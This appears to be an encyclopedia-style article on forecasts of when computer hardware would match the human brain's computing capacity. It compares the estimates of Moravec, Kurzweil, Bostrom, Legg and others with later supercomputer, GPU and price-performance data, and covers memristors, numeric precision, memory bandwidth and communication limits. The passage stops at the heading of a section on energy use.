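# Forecasts of brain-scale computer hardware and the role of memristors in extending hardware growth

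## The argument and the quantities it compares

Forecasts of brain-scale hardware estimate when computers will match the human brain in computing capacity. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known ones, and both used them to argue about when artificial intelligence (AI) would reach human level. By about 2010, engineers could see that transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, would not keep shrinking forever. Some expected a new component, the memristor, to take over when the shrinking stopped.

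With the memristor added, the argument has four premises:

1. The brain performs a finite amount of computation, and researchers can estimate it.
2. Computer hardware will grow to that amount by a date that forecasters can work out.
3. If transistors stop shrinking, memristors will carry the growth on.
4. Hardware of that size brings human-level AI within reach.

### Who held the premises around 2010

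All but the third are older than the working memristor. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) traced them to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Moravec in 1999. In their wording, processing power beyond the brain's becomes cheap within several decades, the software follows within about two more decades, and human-level AI probably exists before 2060. In a blog post about the same work, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) found the hardware step "pretty plausible" and noted that critics usually attack the step from hardware to AI.

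Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, had reached a similar conclusion in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). From the record of the world's fastest computers, he judged that computing power was unlikely to be holding back human-level AI any longer. He thought the main question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms, though more hardware would help the search and make inefficient algorithms usable.

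The memristor premise came from different people. Stan Williams, who led the memristor work at Hewlett-Packard (HP), told reporters in April 2010 that he expected computers to keep getting more compact and power-efficient after transistors could shrink no further, according to eWeek's *HP Labs Outlines Breakthroughs in Memristor Chip Research*. He reasoned that a circuit with memristors needs fewer transistors for the same job, in some cases a tenth as many, according to Semiconductor Digest's *HP* (2010). Leon Chua, the engineer who first proposed the memristor, went further and told the New York Times, "We have the right stuff now to build real brains," as quoted in Discover's *Memristors Getting Closer to Ultra-Fast, Brain-Like Computing, Says HP*.

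At Boston University, Massimiliano Versace and Ben Chandler were writing brain-like software for a chip that HP was developing, with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *The Brain of a New Machine*, Versace and Chandler (2010) called memristors a "crucial enabler" of real AI and expected powerful brainlike systems on cheap hardware within five years. They wanted memristors in order to build a machine that stores and processes data in the same place, as a brain does. This had little to do with extending hardware growth. Between 1997 and 2007, they argued, the processing power of Deep Blue, IBM's 1.4-ton chess computer, had come to fit on a thumbnail-sized chip without bringing AI any closer.

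So the third premise has two readings. Williams expects memristors to prolong the growth that the second premise relies on. Versace and Chandler expect them to make another kind of machine possible, and on that reading the old growth curve hardly matters. It is hard to accept both readings fully, because if adding more ordinary operations does not bring anyone closer to a brain, the date when a supercomputer performs enough of them is of limited interest.

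The question mattered for estimating the risk from AI. In *Risk Estimate* (2009), the AI researcher Abram Demski divided that risk into four estimates: how computing power will grow, how intelligent AI will be with a given amount of it, how likely such an AI is to be unfriendly, and how well people could respond. He thought standard predictions would be adequate only for the growth of computing power.

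Hardware also affects how suddenly AI might arrive. In Shulman and Sandberg's analysis, if the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need about the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for more copies. If the software comes late, hardware will have grown well past the requirement, and the makers could use the surplus, which Shulman and Sandberg call a hardware overhang, to run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote about the same kind of rapid takeoff but declined to assume either that Moore's law would continue or that hardware determines progress in software.

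### What a brain does, in numbers

Most of what neuroscientists know about how the brain processes information concerns signals between nerve cells, or neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical impulse, called a spike, down a fibre that branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience.

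Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated that the human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He considered an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second most plausible, which is lower than many earlier estimates assumed. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. A forecaster must then decide how many operations to count for each arriving spike, and estimates of the brain's computation differ on this number. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the whole brain, given the right software.

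The operations in that figure are floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. Older forecasts, including Moravec's, often use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching something from memory or jumping to another part of the program. On modern chips, a single instruction can also multiply many pairs of numbers, so there is no fixed conversion rate between MIPS and FLOP/s. Converting a million MIPS to 10^12 FLOP/s assumes one FLOP per instruction.

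A computer's speed in FLOP/s also depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. Scientific computing mostly uses 64-bit numbers, graphics 32-bit, and neural networks 16-bit or shorter. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor (GPU) much used for AI, at up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is its speed with 16-bit multiplications. Its speed is about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits and about 7 × 10^12 at 64 bits. Legg's post mixes figures for two precisions. His supercomputer figures come from LINPACK, a test that solves large systems of equations at 64 bits, while his figure of 10^13 FLOP/s for a PC with two good graphics cards is for 32 bits.

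### Which computer has to match it

"A computer" can mean the largest supercomputer in the world, one chip, or whatever 1,000 dollars will buy, which was Kurzweil's usual measure. Carlsmith's prices and speeds for 2020 show how much the choice matters. The last row is the V100's figures divided by ten.

| Machine, 2020 | Price | FLOP/s | Compared with 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku supercomputer | about $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 (64-bit) | 400 times as much |
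| One V100 | about $10,000 | 10^14 (16-bit) | one tenth |
| $1,000 worth of V100 | $1,000 | 10^13 (16-bit) | one hundredth |

If capacity for a given price doubles every two years, a tenfold shortfall takes 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years, to close, and a hundredfold shortfall takes a little over thirteen years. From the same estimate of the brain and the same year's prices, a forecaster could say that hardware had already matched the brain, or would match it around 2027, or around 2033. The V100 also delivers about 25 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as Fugaku, partly because of the lower precision and partly because a bare chip's price leaves out the memory, wiring and cooling that a whole supercomputer needs.

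Disagreement over the measure can be even wider. In the same year, AIP Publishing summarised a paper on brain-like computing that put state-of-the-art computers at about the level of an insect brain in instructions per second, with the human brain about a million times larger in scale. Carlsmith's central estimate, by contrast, put Fugaku far above a human brain.

### Four trends under one name

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the observation behind Moore's law in 1965, in a paper whose graphs Brooks reproduces. He originally said the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* credits the name to Carver Mead, around 1970. The usual doubling time today is two years, though eighteen months is also common. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase (2^5), doubling every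 eighteen months gives about 100-fold, and doubling every year gives 1,024-fold. The factor of 32 also indicates the size of the hardware overhang. If the software for human-level AI arrived ten years after the hardware became affordable, the original budget would buy enough hardware to run 32 copies.

People also disagree about what doubles. The blog text *What Is Singularity* (2010) lists Moore's laws for chip speed, memory, disk storage per dollar and internet connectivity, and mentions a dozen other variants. Forecasters of brain-scale hardware need to distinguish four trends.

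Moore himself wrote about transistor count, the number of switches that fit on a chip. This number alone doesn't measure how fast the switches run or how much they cost.

Dennard scaling is the increase in speed at constant power density that comes from shrinking transistors. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power of roughly P = C × V² × f, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. If its dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of k, the capacitance falls to C/k and the voltage to V/k, while the transistor can switch k times as often. Its power becomes (C/k) × (V²/k²) × (k × f), which is P/k². The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, so the chip runs k times faster without giving off more heat.

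This ended around 2005. At low voltages transistors leak too much current when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage with each shrink. Versace and Chandler put the working voltage of silicon logic at close to 1 volt, compared with about 0.1 volts in the brain. If V stays fixed while everything else follows the old rules, each transistor uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many in the same area gives off twice the heat. So manufacturers held clock speeds at a few billion cycles a second and used the extra transistors to add processors that work in parallel. This helps neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications that can run at the same time, much more than it helps programs whose steps must run in order. *Novel Chip Architecture Could Extend Moore's Law* (MIT Technology Review, 2007) described shrinking as the best way to make chips both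 faster and cheaper, but the claim about speed was already out of date.

Most forecasters need price-performance, the computation that a dollar buys. An investor's chart, *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), shows computation per dollar growing by a factor of 10^19 over about 120 years, which is 63 doublings, or one every 1.9 years. More than half of that period came before Moore's paper, so transistor count alone cannot explain the trend. Price-performance can also keep improving for a time after transistors stop shrinking, if designers find better uses for the transistors they have. The chart's most recent gains came from moving work from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips built for neural networks.

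Every chart of record machines reflects total spending on computers as well as technical progress. An agency that pays ten times as much for its next supercomputer gets roughly ten times the performance even if the technology has not improved. Legg's graph of the fastest computers over fifty years includes the effect of increased spending, so a forecaster who used it to estimate the cost of computation would expect prices to fall too quickly.

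### What the memristor was meant to add

A memristor is a two-terminal component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. It keeps that resistance when the power is off, so it can store a number as a resistance.

Chua proposed the memristor on theoretical grounds in 1971, and Williams's team at HP announced a working one in 2008. In 2010, Physics Today's *Logic trick with memristors may transform the silicon chip* reported that memristors could also perform logic operations, which would allow computation inside the memory. Williams told Science News in *Down with the transistor* that memristors might pack up to 100 times more densely than transistors. HP had announced a chip design in 2007 with a crossbar, a grid of wires with a switch at each crossing. It said the design would leave room for eight times more transistors of the same size.

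If density doubles every two years, an eightfold gain equals six years of Moore's law and a 100-fold gain equals about thirteen. In this sense, memristors might have added a decade. But both are one-time gains in density. To continue a trend, a technology has to keep improving after it first appears, and for premise 2 the improvement has to increase the amount of computation a dollar buys.

### Running a mind and training one

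The fourth premise depends on what "human-level AI" means. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Carlsmith wrote, complained in a 2016 review of AI timelines that forecasts rarely gave a precise definition of the capability they predicted. The term could mean a machine that can replace the median worker in 70% of occupations after a year's training, or one that matches a highly skilled AI researcher at any cost, and the dates for the two could be far apart.

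A second ambiguity is whether the hardware is for running a system or training it. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a system at a given speed, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. Estimates of the brain's computation refer to running compute, but engineers make modern AI by training, which means running a system repeatedly while adjusting it. Carlsmith gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played about 5 million games of Go in training.

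One quantity is a rate and the other is a total, so multiplying the rate by time gives the total. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s completes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A computer running at Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain would have needed ten years to do that, and a single V100 at full speed would have needed a hundred. The essay *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the same difference between running and training a model to explain why a supercomputer that could already run a brain-sized AI had not produced one.

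Moravec and Kurzweil knew that hardware needs software and argued separately that the software would be developed. By 2020, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was instead using brain estimates as one input in estimating the cost of training such a system.

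## When hardware was forecast to match the brain, and when it did

A forecast of when hardware will match the brain depends on the amount of computation required, the type of machine considered and the rate of hardware growth. Moravec changed his assumptions about all three over the years.

### Moravec's rising threshold

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave a history of his own forecast dates. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations a second. He thought a project on the scale of Apollo could reach that in about ten years by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars. Transistors had been getting a hundred times cheaper each decade, halving in price every eighteen months.

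Nobody funded the project. The computers that AI researchers used had run at about 1 MIPS for twenty years, and they stayed at that speed for another fifteen. Their price fell from about a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands in the mid-1980s. Price-performance improved as Moravec expected, but researchers used the improvement to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the estimate to 10^13 by scaling up from the computation done by the retina. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that figure before 2010 and a $1,000 home computer to reach it by 2030. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described long-run growth as a thousandfold every twenty years, or a doubling every two years. The dates in *Mind Children* require slightly faster growth, because a 10,000-fold fall in price over about twenty years means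 that computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months.

Hardware beat both forecast dates. Japan's Earth Simulator, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, passed 10^13 FLOP/s on LINPACK in 2002. Moravec reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had done the same for about $6 million with 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers. At Carlsmith's prices for 2020, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is ten years ahead of the date for the home computer, although the $1,000 covered only a tenth of the price of a bare chip, not a complete computer.

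In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the threshold again, to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. He thought the largest supercomputers of the day were within a factor of a hundred of this. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade and $1,000 machines to reach it in the 2020s. He wrote that capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s, and he thought the pace might quicken further.

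The supercomputer date was right, because IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005. The $1,000 date is harder to judge. Nvidia rates its GeForce RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at $999, at somewhat more than 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. But Moravec meant a general-purpose computer that could run any program at that speed. A desktop processor alone runs at roughly a million MIPS, about a hundredth of the speed he forecast.

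By 2008 he had become more cautious. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he kept the threshold at 10^14 instructions per second, put a home computer at 10,000 MIPS, and allowed 20 or 30 years to close the gap. That 10,000-fold increase takes 13.3 doublings, so he was now assuming one every 18 to 27 months. At the annual doubling of his 1998 paper, the gap would have closed in about 2021.

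### Bostrom's two thresholds

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) forecast only when supercomputers would match the brain. He extrapolated from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, using doubling times of twelve and eighteen months. His lower threshold, Moravec's 10^14, was six doublings away, and he expected supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. For his upper threshold of 10^17, for simulating every neuron individually, he needed sixteen doublings and gave 2015 or 2024.

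Supercomputers reached both thresholds within the forecast ranges. Blue Gene/L met the lower one in 2005. China's Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest machine in 2017, fell just short of the upper one at 9.3 × 10^16, a figure that *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) still lists. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed the upper threshold in June 2018 with 1.2 × 10^17. Over those twenty years, the record doubled about every fifteen months.

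This result is better than Bostrom's own view of the method suggested. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and that the silicon technology of the time would reach its physical limit around 2007. Dennard scaling did end at about that time, but supercomputers kept getting more powerful because their builders added more processors, and later GPUs, and spent more money.

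Bostrom also allowed up to ten extra years before AI researchers would get machines as large as the best supercomputers. There was no such wait for the upper threshold. In 2018 Google announced a cluster of its own AI chips, called TPUs, with more than 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

### What a thousand dollars buys

Kurzweil chose a much harder target. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by around 2020. He gave the same date in an essay that Scientific American put online with its report on robots, adding that the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains by 2029. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he lowered the estimate to 10^16 calculations a second and still said around 2020, citing the semiconductor industry's projections. *The Singularity Is Near*, also from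 2005, includes a more conservative forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

The growth rate Kurzweil's forecast required depends on the starting computer. The $1,099 laptop in Moravec's 2008 article ran 10^10 instructions per second, so reaching 10^16 by 2020 would require doubling every seven months. In 2009, Legg's PC with two high-end graphics cards cost more but ran at 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits, and from there doubling every year would nearly be enough.

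Neither happened. In 2020, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s of 16-bit computing on a V100, and perhaps ten times that on gaming cards, so Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. If price-performance doubles every two years, closing that gap would take 13 to 20 years, which moves his date to between 2033 and 2040. His forecast for 2029 looks worse, because a thousand brains, by his estimate, perform 10^19 calculations a second, about 100,000 times what the RTX 5080 does.

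Supercomputers passed 10^16 in 2011 with Japan's K computer, so most of Kurzweil's error comes from the $1,000 price he set. Moravec had argued in 1998 that price matters because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human being when millions of real ones were available cheaply.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, found this reasoning hard to follow. Grace (2015) pointed out that a $1,000 computer matching the brain, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour, while a person earns several hundred times as much. She expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, roughly the value of a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years. That price is a thousand times Moravec's, which makes the forecast date a little over a decade earlier.

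Moravec's own paper contains an even stronger reason to pay more. He expected supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's computer to do the training at the factory, and the makers to copy the result into every robot. The cost of the supercomputers would then be spread over all the copies, and the $1,000 limit would apply only to the hardware in each robot.

Grace replaced the price of a machine with the price of an hour's use. She estimated that one FLOP/s of capacity cost about $10^-13 an hour in 2015 and was getting ten times cheaper every four years, which is a doubling of price-performance every fourteen or fifteen months. Multiplying that price by an estimate of the brain gives an hourly wage for the hardware, which she compared with a person paid $100 an hour:

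- Moravec's 10^14 instructions a second, which she converted to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, cost $3 an hour in 2015 and had become cheaper than the person in about 2009.
- Kurzweil's 10^16 cost $1,000 an hour and would reach $100 in about 2019.
- Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18, from 2008, cost $100,000 an hour and would reach $100 in 2027.
- Their more detailed simulations, at 10^22 and 10^25, would get there in 2043 and 2055.

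The 2019 date proved correct. A V100 cost $10,000 in 2020, or 38 cents an hour if run continuously for three years. A hundred of them, which provide 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits, therefore cost $38 an hour, excluding electricity and the rest of the machine. The 2027 date looks likely to be wrong. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and has sold for around $30,000. A thousand of them cost over $1,100 an hour by the same calculation, and even with better chips, a tenfold drop by next year would be surprising.

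Sandberg and Bostrom also asked when a $1 million project could buy 10^18 FLOP/s. According to Grace, they got 2019 by extending the trend for supercomputers and 2042 by extending the trend for ordinary computers. At $30,000 a chip, $1 million buys 33 H100s, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The 2019 date was much too early, and the 2042 date may be too late, since the remaining 30-fold increase would take only ten years if performance per dollar doubled every two years.

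### Legg's forecast at two precisions

In December 2009 Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. He thought the trend was heading towards 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed a bit after 2020. The record was then 1.8 × 10^15, so the first prediction required speed to double about every fourteen months. His graph showed LINPACK scores, which measure performance in 64-bit arithmetic.

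At the end of 2020 Fugaku held the record with 4.4 × 10^17, a little under half of what Legg had predicted. The first machine to pass 10^18 on an official list was Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, which scored 1.1 × 10^18 in June 2022. According to press reports from 2021, two Chinese machines passed 10^18 earlier that year, but their owners never submitted them for ranking. Either way, Legg's forecast was good, since the milestone came only a year or two late after a decade in which the record had grown about 250-fold.

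The second prediction is not on track. In November, TOP500 (2026) ranked LineShine, in Shenzhen, first at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It is one of five machines at or above 10^18. The record has doubled once in the four years since Frontier, and it would have to grow 45-fold in just over three years to reach 10^20 before 2030. A supercomputer would pass 10^20 on LINPACK in about 2037 at the average pace since Summit, a doubling every 23 months, or in about 2048 at the pace since Frontier.

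Counting 16-bit operations gives different dates. Summit, which took the LINPACK record past 10^17 FLOP/s in 2018, contained 27,648 V100s. Each could do about 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, for a total of nearly 3 × 10^18. By that measure, Legg's first date was two years too late. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI reached 200,000 accelerators in its Colossus cluster. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, they total 2 × 10^20, so hardware reached Legg's second level about five years before his date.

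Some of the difference between 2 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^20 comes from the size of the machines. The best evidence for how much is Eagle, a Microsoft machine ranked seventh on the current list, which scored 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s on LINPACK with 14,400 H100s, or 3.9 × 10^13 per chip. At that rate, 200,000 H100s would score 7.8 × 10^18, which is 3.5 times LineShine's score. The remaining factor of about 26, which is most of the difference, comes from switching from measured 64-bit speed to rated 16-bit speed. Even a cluster of 200,000 H100s would fall far short of 10^20 on the test that Legg used.

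The calculation also means that the official list no longer includes the fastest machines. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine would not make the top five if the large cloud companies submitted their systems. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November list are new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, and the list's combined speed rose by just 4.4% in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the ranking's organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up the hardware, not to slower technical progress. Forecasts based on the list now reflect what governments and laboratories can afford when competing with those companies for hardware.

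The forecasters' own assumptions favour using lower precision to compare computers with the brain. Moravec gave each synapse 8 bits of memory and Bostrom counted 5 bits for each signal, and neither requires 64-bit arithmetic. Legg's argument was also about machine learning, and he noted in the same post that graphics cards trained one kind of neural network about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

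But lower precision speeds up some machines more than others. LineShine reached 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s on a version of the test that allows shorter numbers. TOP500 called this 3.6-fold gain modest, because LineShine's processors have no special circuits for shorter numbers. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge with over 4,000 AMD accelerators, does 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 64 bits, 2 × 10^19 at 8 bits and 4 × 10^19 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Its 4-bit speed is 126 times its 64-bit speed. If the brain does 10^18 operations a second, Lux matches about a third of a brain at 64 bits and forty brains at 4 bits.

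### The crossing dates

The table gives the year in which each kind of hardware reached each of five estimates of the brain's computation. Years after 2026 are projections. From lowest to highest, the estimates are Moravec's from 1988, Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, Bostrom's upper threshold, Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18, and 10^21. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

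| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Top supercomputer, 64-bit LINPACK | Largest AI cluster, rated 16-bit | One accelerator, rated 16-bit | $1,000 of hardware, rated 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2002 | by 2009 (32-bit) | 2016 | about 2020 |
| 10^15 | 2008 | by 2017 | 2022 | 2028–2033 |
| 10^17 | 2018 | 2018 | about 2035 | 2036–2047 |
| 10^18 | 2022 | 2020 | about 2040 | 2040–2053 |
| 10^21 | 2043–2062 | by 2026 | about 2057 | 2052–2073 |

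The supercomputers are the Earth Simulator, IBM's Roadrunner, Summit and Frontier. The projection to 10^21 starts from LineShine and uses the two growth rates above, a doubling every 23 months or every four years.

The early dates for AI clusters are the latest possible ones. Legg's PC shows that 10^13 was within reach of any research group by 2009, and Google had a cluster of TPUs well above 10^15 in 2017. The date for 10^18 comes from a machine with 10,000 GPUs that Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020, assuming the GPUs were V100s. The evidence for 10^21 is a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which ITPro reported in November 2026. The two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of 2,120,369 H100s. The larger must have at least half of that, or about 1.06 × 10^21 FLOP/s if the ratio of the newer chips' 16-bit performance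 to the H100's is the same as in Epoch's count. This is the rated capacity of a whole site, and its owner may split it among many separate jobs.

For single accelerators, the first two entries are Nvidia's P100 and H100. Lux's chips each do about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits and, since halving the precision usually doubles the speed, about 2.5 × 10^15 at 16 bits. That is 25 times the speed of the V100 eight years earlier, a doubling every 21 months. The projections continue at that rate, which is probably optimistic. Manufacturers got part of the gain by putting more silicon into each package and running it at several times the power, which they cannot do indefinitely.

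The last column starts from Carlsmith's prices for 2020. The earlier date in each range assumes Grace's tenfold gain every four years, and the later date assumes a doubling every two years. The RTX 5080, at somewhat over 10^14 FLOP/s in 2025, falls between the two trend lines or slightly above them, depending on how one counts its 16-bit operations. It is also a gaming card, which Nvidia sells at a much lower price per operation than its data-centre chips.

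Someone who read Legg and Kurzweil in 2010 could reasonably have expected brain-scale hardware within about a decade. This came true for the world's largest machines, which had already passed Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 by 2010 and reached 10^17 in 2018 and 10^18 in 2020 or 2022, depending on the precision. In the same decade, $1,000 of hardware reached only Moravec's 1988 estimate, the lowest in the table. Carlsmith's 10^15 is still a few years off at that price. Estimates of 10^17 and above are forecast to be reached in the late 2030s at the earliest, both for $1,000 of hardware and for a single chip, though the single-chip dates are slightly earlier.

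Only the largest AI sites reach 10^21 FLOP/s, and only at low precision. No machine of any kind is yet fast enough for Sandberg and Bostrom's most detailed simulations. The 96 large AI data centres that Epoch tracks have the combined computing power of 15.8 million H100s, according to ITPro, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. A simulation that needed 10^22 FLOP/s would use well over half of that total, and one that needed 10^25 would need about 600 times the total.

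## What operation counts leave out: memory, communication and energy

The crossing dates above compare only arithmetic speed. A computer also has to store the strength of every synapse, move it to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and send the results to where they will be used next. If any of this takes longer than the arithmetic, a machine with enough FLOP/s will still run slower than a brain.

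### The cost of fetching a number

Nearly all computers keep their data in memory chips and do arithmetic in a separate processor, a design called the von Neumann architecture. To multiply a stored number, the processor first has to fetch it over wires. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that multiplying two 32-bit numbers used about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on the chips of the time. Fetching one such number from a separate memory chip used 650 to 1,300 picojoules, at least 160 times as much.

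Fetching data from memory is also slow. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only 1.7 × 10^12 of those numbers a second (3.35 terabytes). The arithmetic circuits stay busy only if the program does about 600 operations with each number it fetches.

A synapse stores information and computes with it in the same place. Its strength, a physical property of the junction, scales the effect of each arriving spike, and the receiving neuron adds up the effects from all its synapses. These steps amount to multiplication and addition without having to fetch the synapse's strength from a separate memory.

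Sending the spike still takes most of the energy. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 of the brain's 17 to 20 watts. Communication takes 1.67 watts of that, computation takes only 0.05, and changes to synapses take the rest. So the brain also uses far more energy to move signals than to compute with them. It saves energy by avoiding the traffic between memory and processor.

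### Storing and reading 10^14 synapses

At one byte per synapse, storing the strengths of 10^14 synapses, the low end of Carlsmith's range, takes 100 terabytes. If a program reads all of this data ten times a second, the memory must deliver 1,000 terabytes a second. The table shows how many chips this takes for the H100, Nvidia's B300 from 2025, and the LX2, the processor in the LineShine supercomputer. The LX2 figures count only its fast memory.

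| Chip | Fast memory | Bandwidth | Chips to hold 100 TB | Chips to read it 10 times a second | Chips for 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,250 | 299 | 1 (16-bit) |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 348 | 125 | 1 (16-bit) |
| LX2 | 32 GB | 4 TB/s | 3,125 | 250 | 17 (64-bit) |

Memory capacity is the tightest limit on all three chips, and arithmetic is the loosest. Holding the synapses takes 1,250 H100s, which cost $37.5 million at $30,000 each, but one H100 can do the arithmetic. If memory and arithmetic per dollar both double every two years, this 1,250-fold difference in cost delays the forecast date by about twenty years. Using cheaper, slower memory narrows the gap. Each LX2 also has 256 GB of ordinary memory, and 348 LX2s could hold all the synapses with that memory included.

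Bandwidth becomes the tighter limit if the program has to read all of its memory more than 42 times a second, which is the maximum rate for an H100. A program that reread every synapse each millisecond would need almost 30,000 H100s. Simulators avoid this by reading a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, the simulator reads 10^14 bytes a second, which 30 H100s could deliver if the bytes were stored next to each other.

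In a brain-scale model with 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, each neuron has about 1,000 outgoing connections. If these are spread at random over 1,250 chips, a spike needs about one byte from each chip, but a GPU fetches at least 32 bytes at a time. The traffic rises to 3.2 × 10^15 bytes a second, which would use the full memory bandwidth of 955 H100s, so bandwidth becomes nearly as tight a limit as capacity. Real brains have many short connections, so a careful layout would reduce this traffic.

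### Communication measured in TEPS

When a model is spread over thousands of chips, the chips have to exchange spikes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimated the amount of communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from supercomputing. In the Graph500 benchmark, a computer stores a very large random network of points and links, starts at one point, and follows the links outwards until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links, or edges, it follows per second. The task involves very little arithmetic, so the score depends mainly on memory and the wiring between processors.

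AI Impacts estimated the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) by treating each synapse as an edge and each spike that reaches a synapse as one traversal. Its estimate was 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, within the range that Carlsmith's figures give. IBM's Sequoia held the computer record at the time with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of AI Impacts' range.

The comparison is approximate. A point in the benchmark has 32 links on average, compared with thousands for a neuron, although AI Impacts expected this to make little difference. The brain's local wiring should be easier to handle than a random network, but TEPS measures only total throughput, while a simulator must deliver each spike in time for the simulation step that uses it.

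Nvidia set the record on the November 2025 Graph500 list, 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, with 8,192 H100s in a commercial data centre. That is towards the upper end of the brain's range. Each H100 traversed 5 × 10^10 edges a second on average. In the time it took to traverse one edge, the chip could have done 20,000 16-bit operations.

By this measure, the cost of matching the brain has fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. In 2015 it estimated that cost at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It assumed that TEPS would get ten times cheaper every four years, and so expected the cost to reach $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028. At Nvidia's rate, matching the brain takes between 360 and 12,800 H100s. Spread over three years, the cost of the chips alone is $410 to $14,600 an hour. That is an elevenfold fall in ten and a half years, compared with the roughly 400-fold fall that AI Impacts' assumption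 implies. If prices keep falling at the slower rate, the cost will reach $100 an hour between the early 2030s and the late 2040s. The estimate is rough because it compares one record-setting run with an average price from 2015.

### Twenty watts

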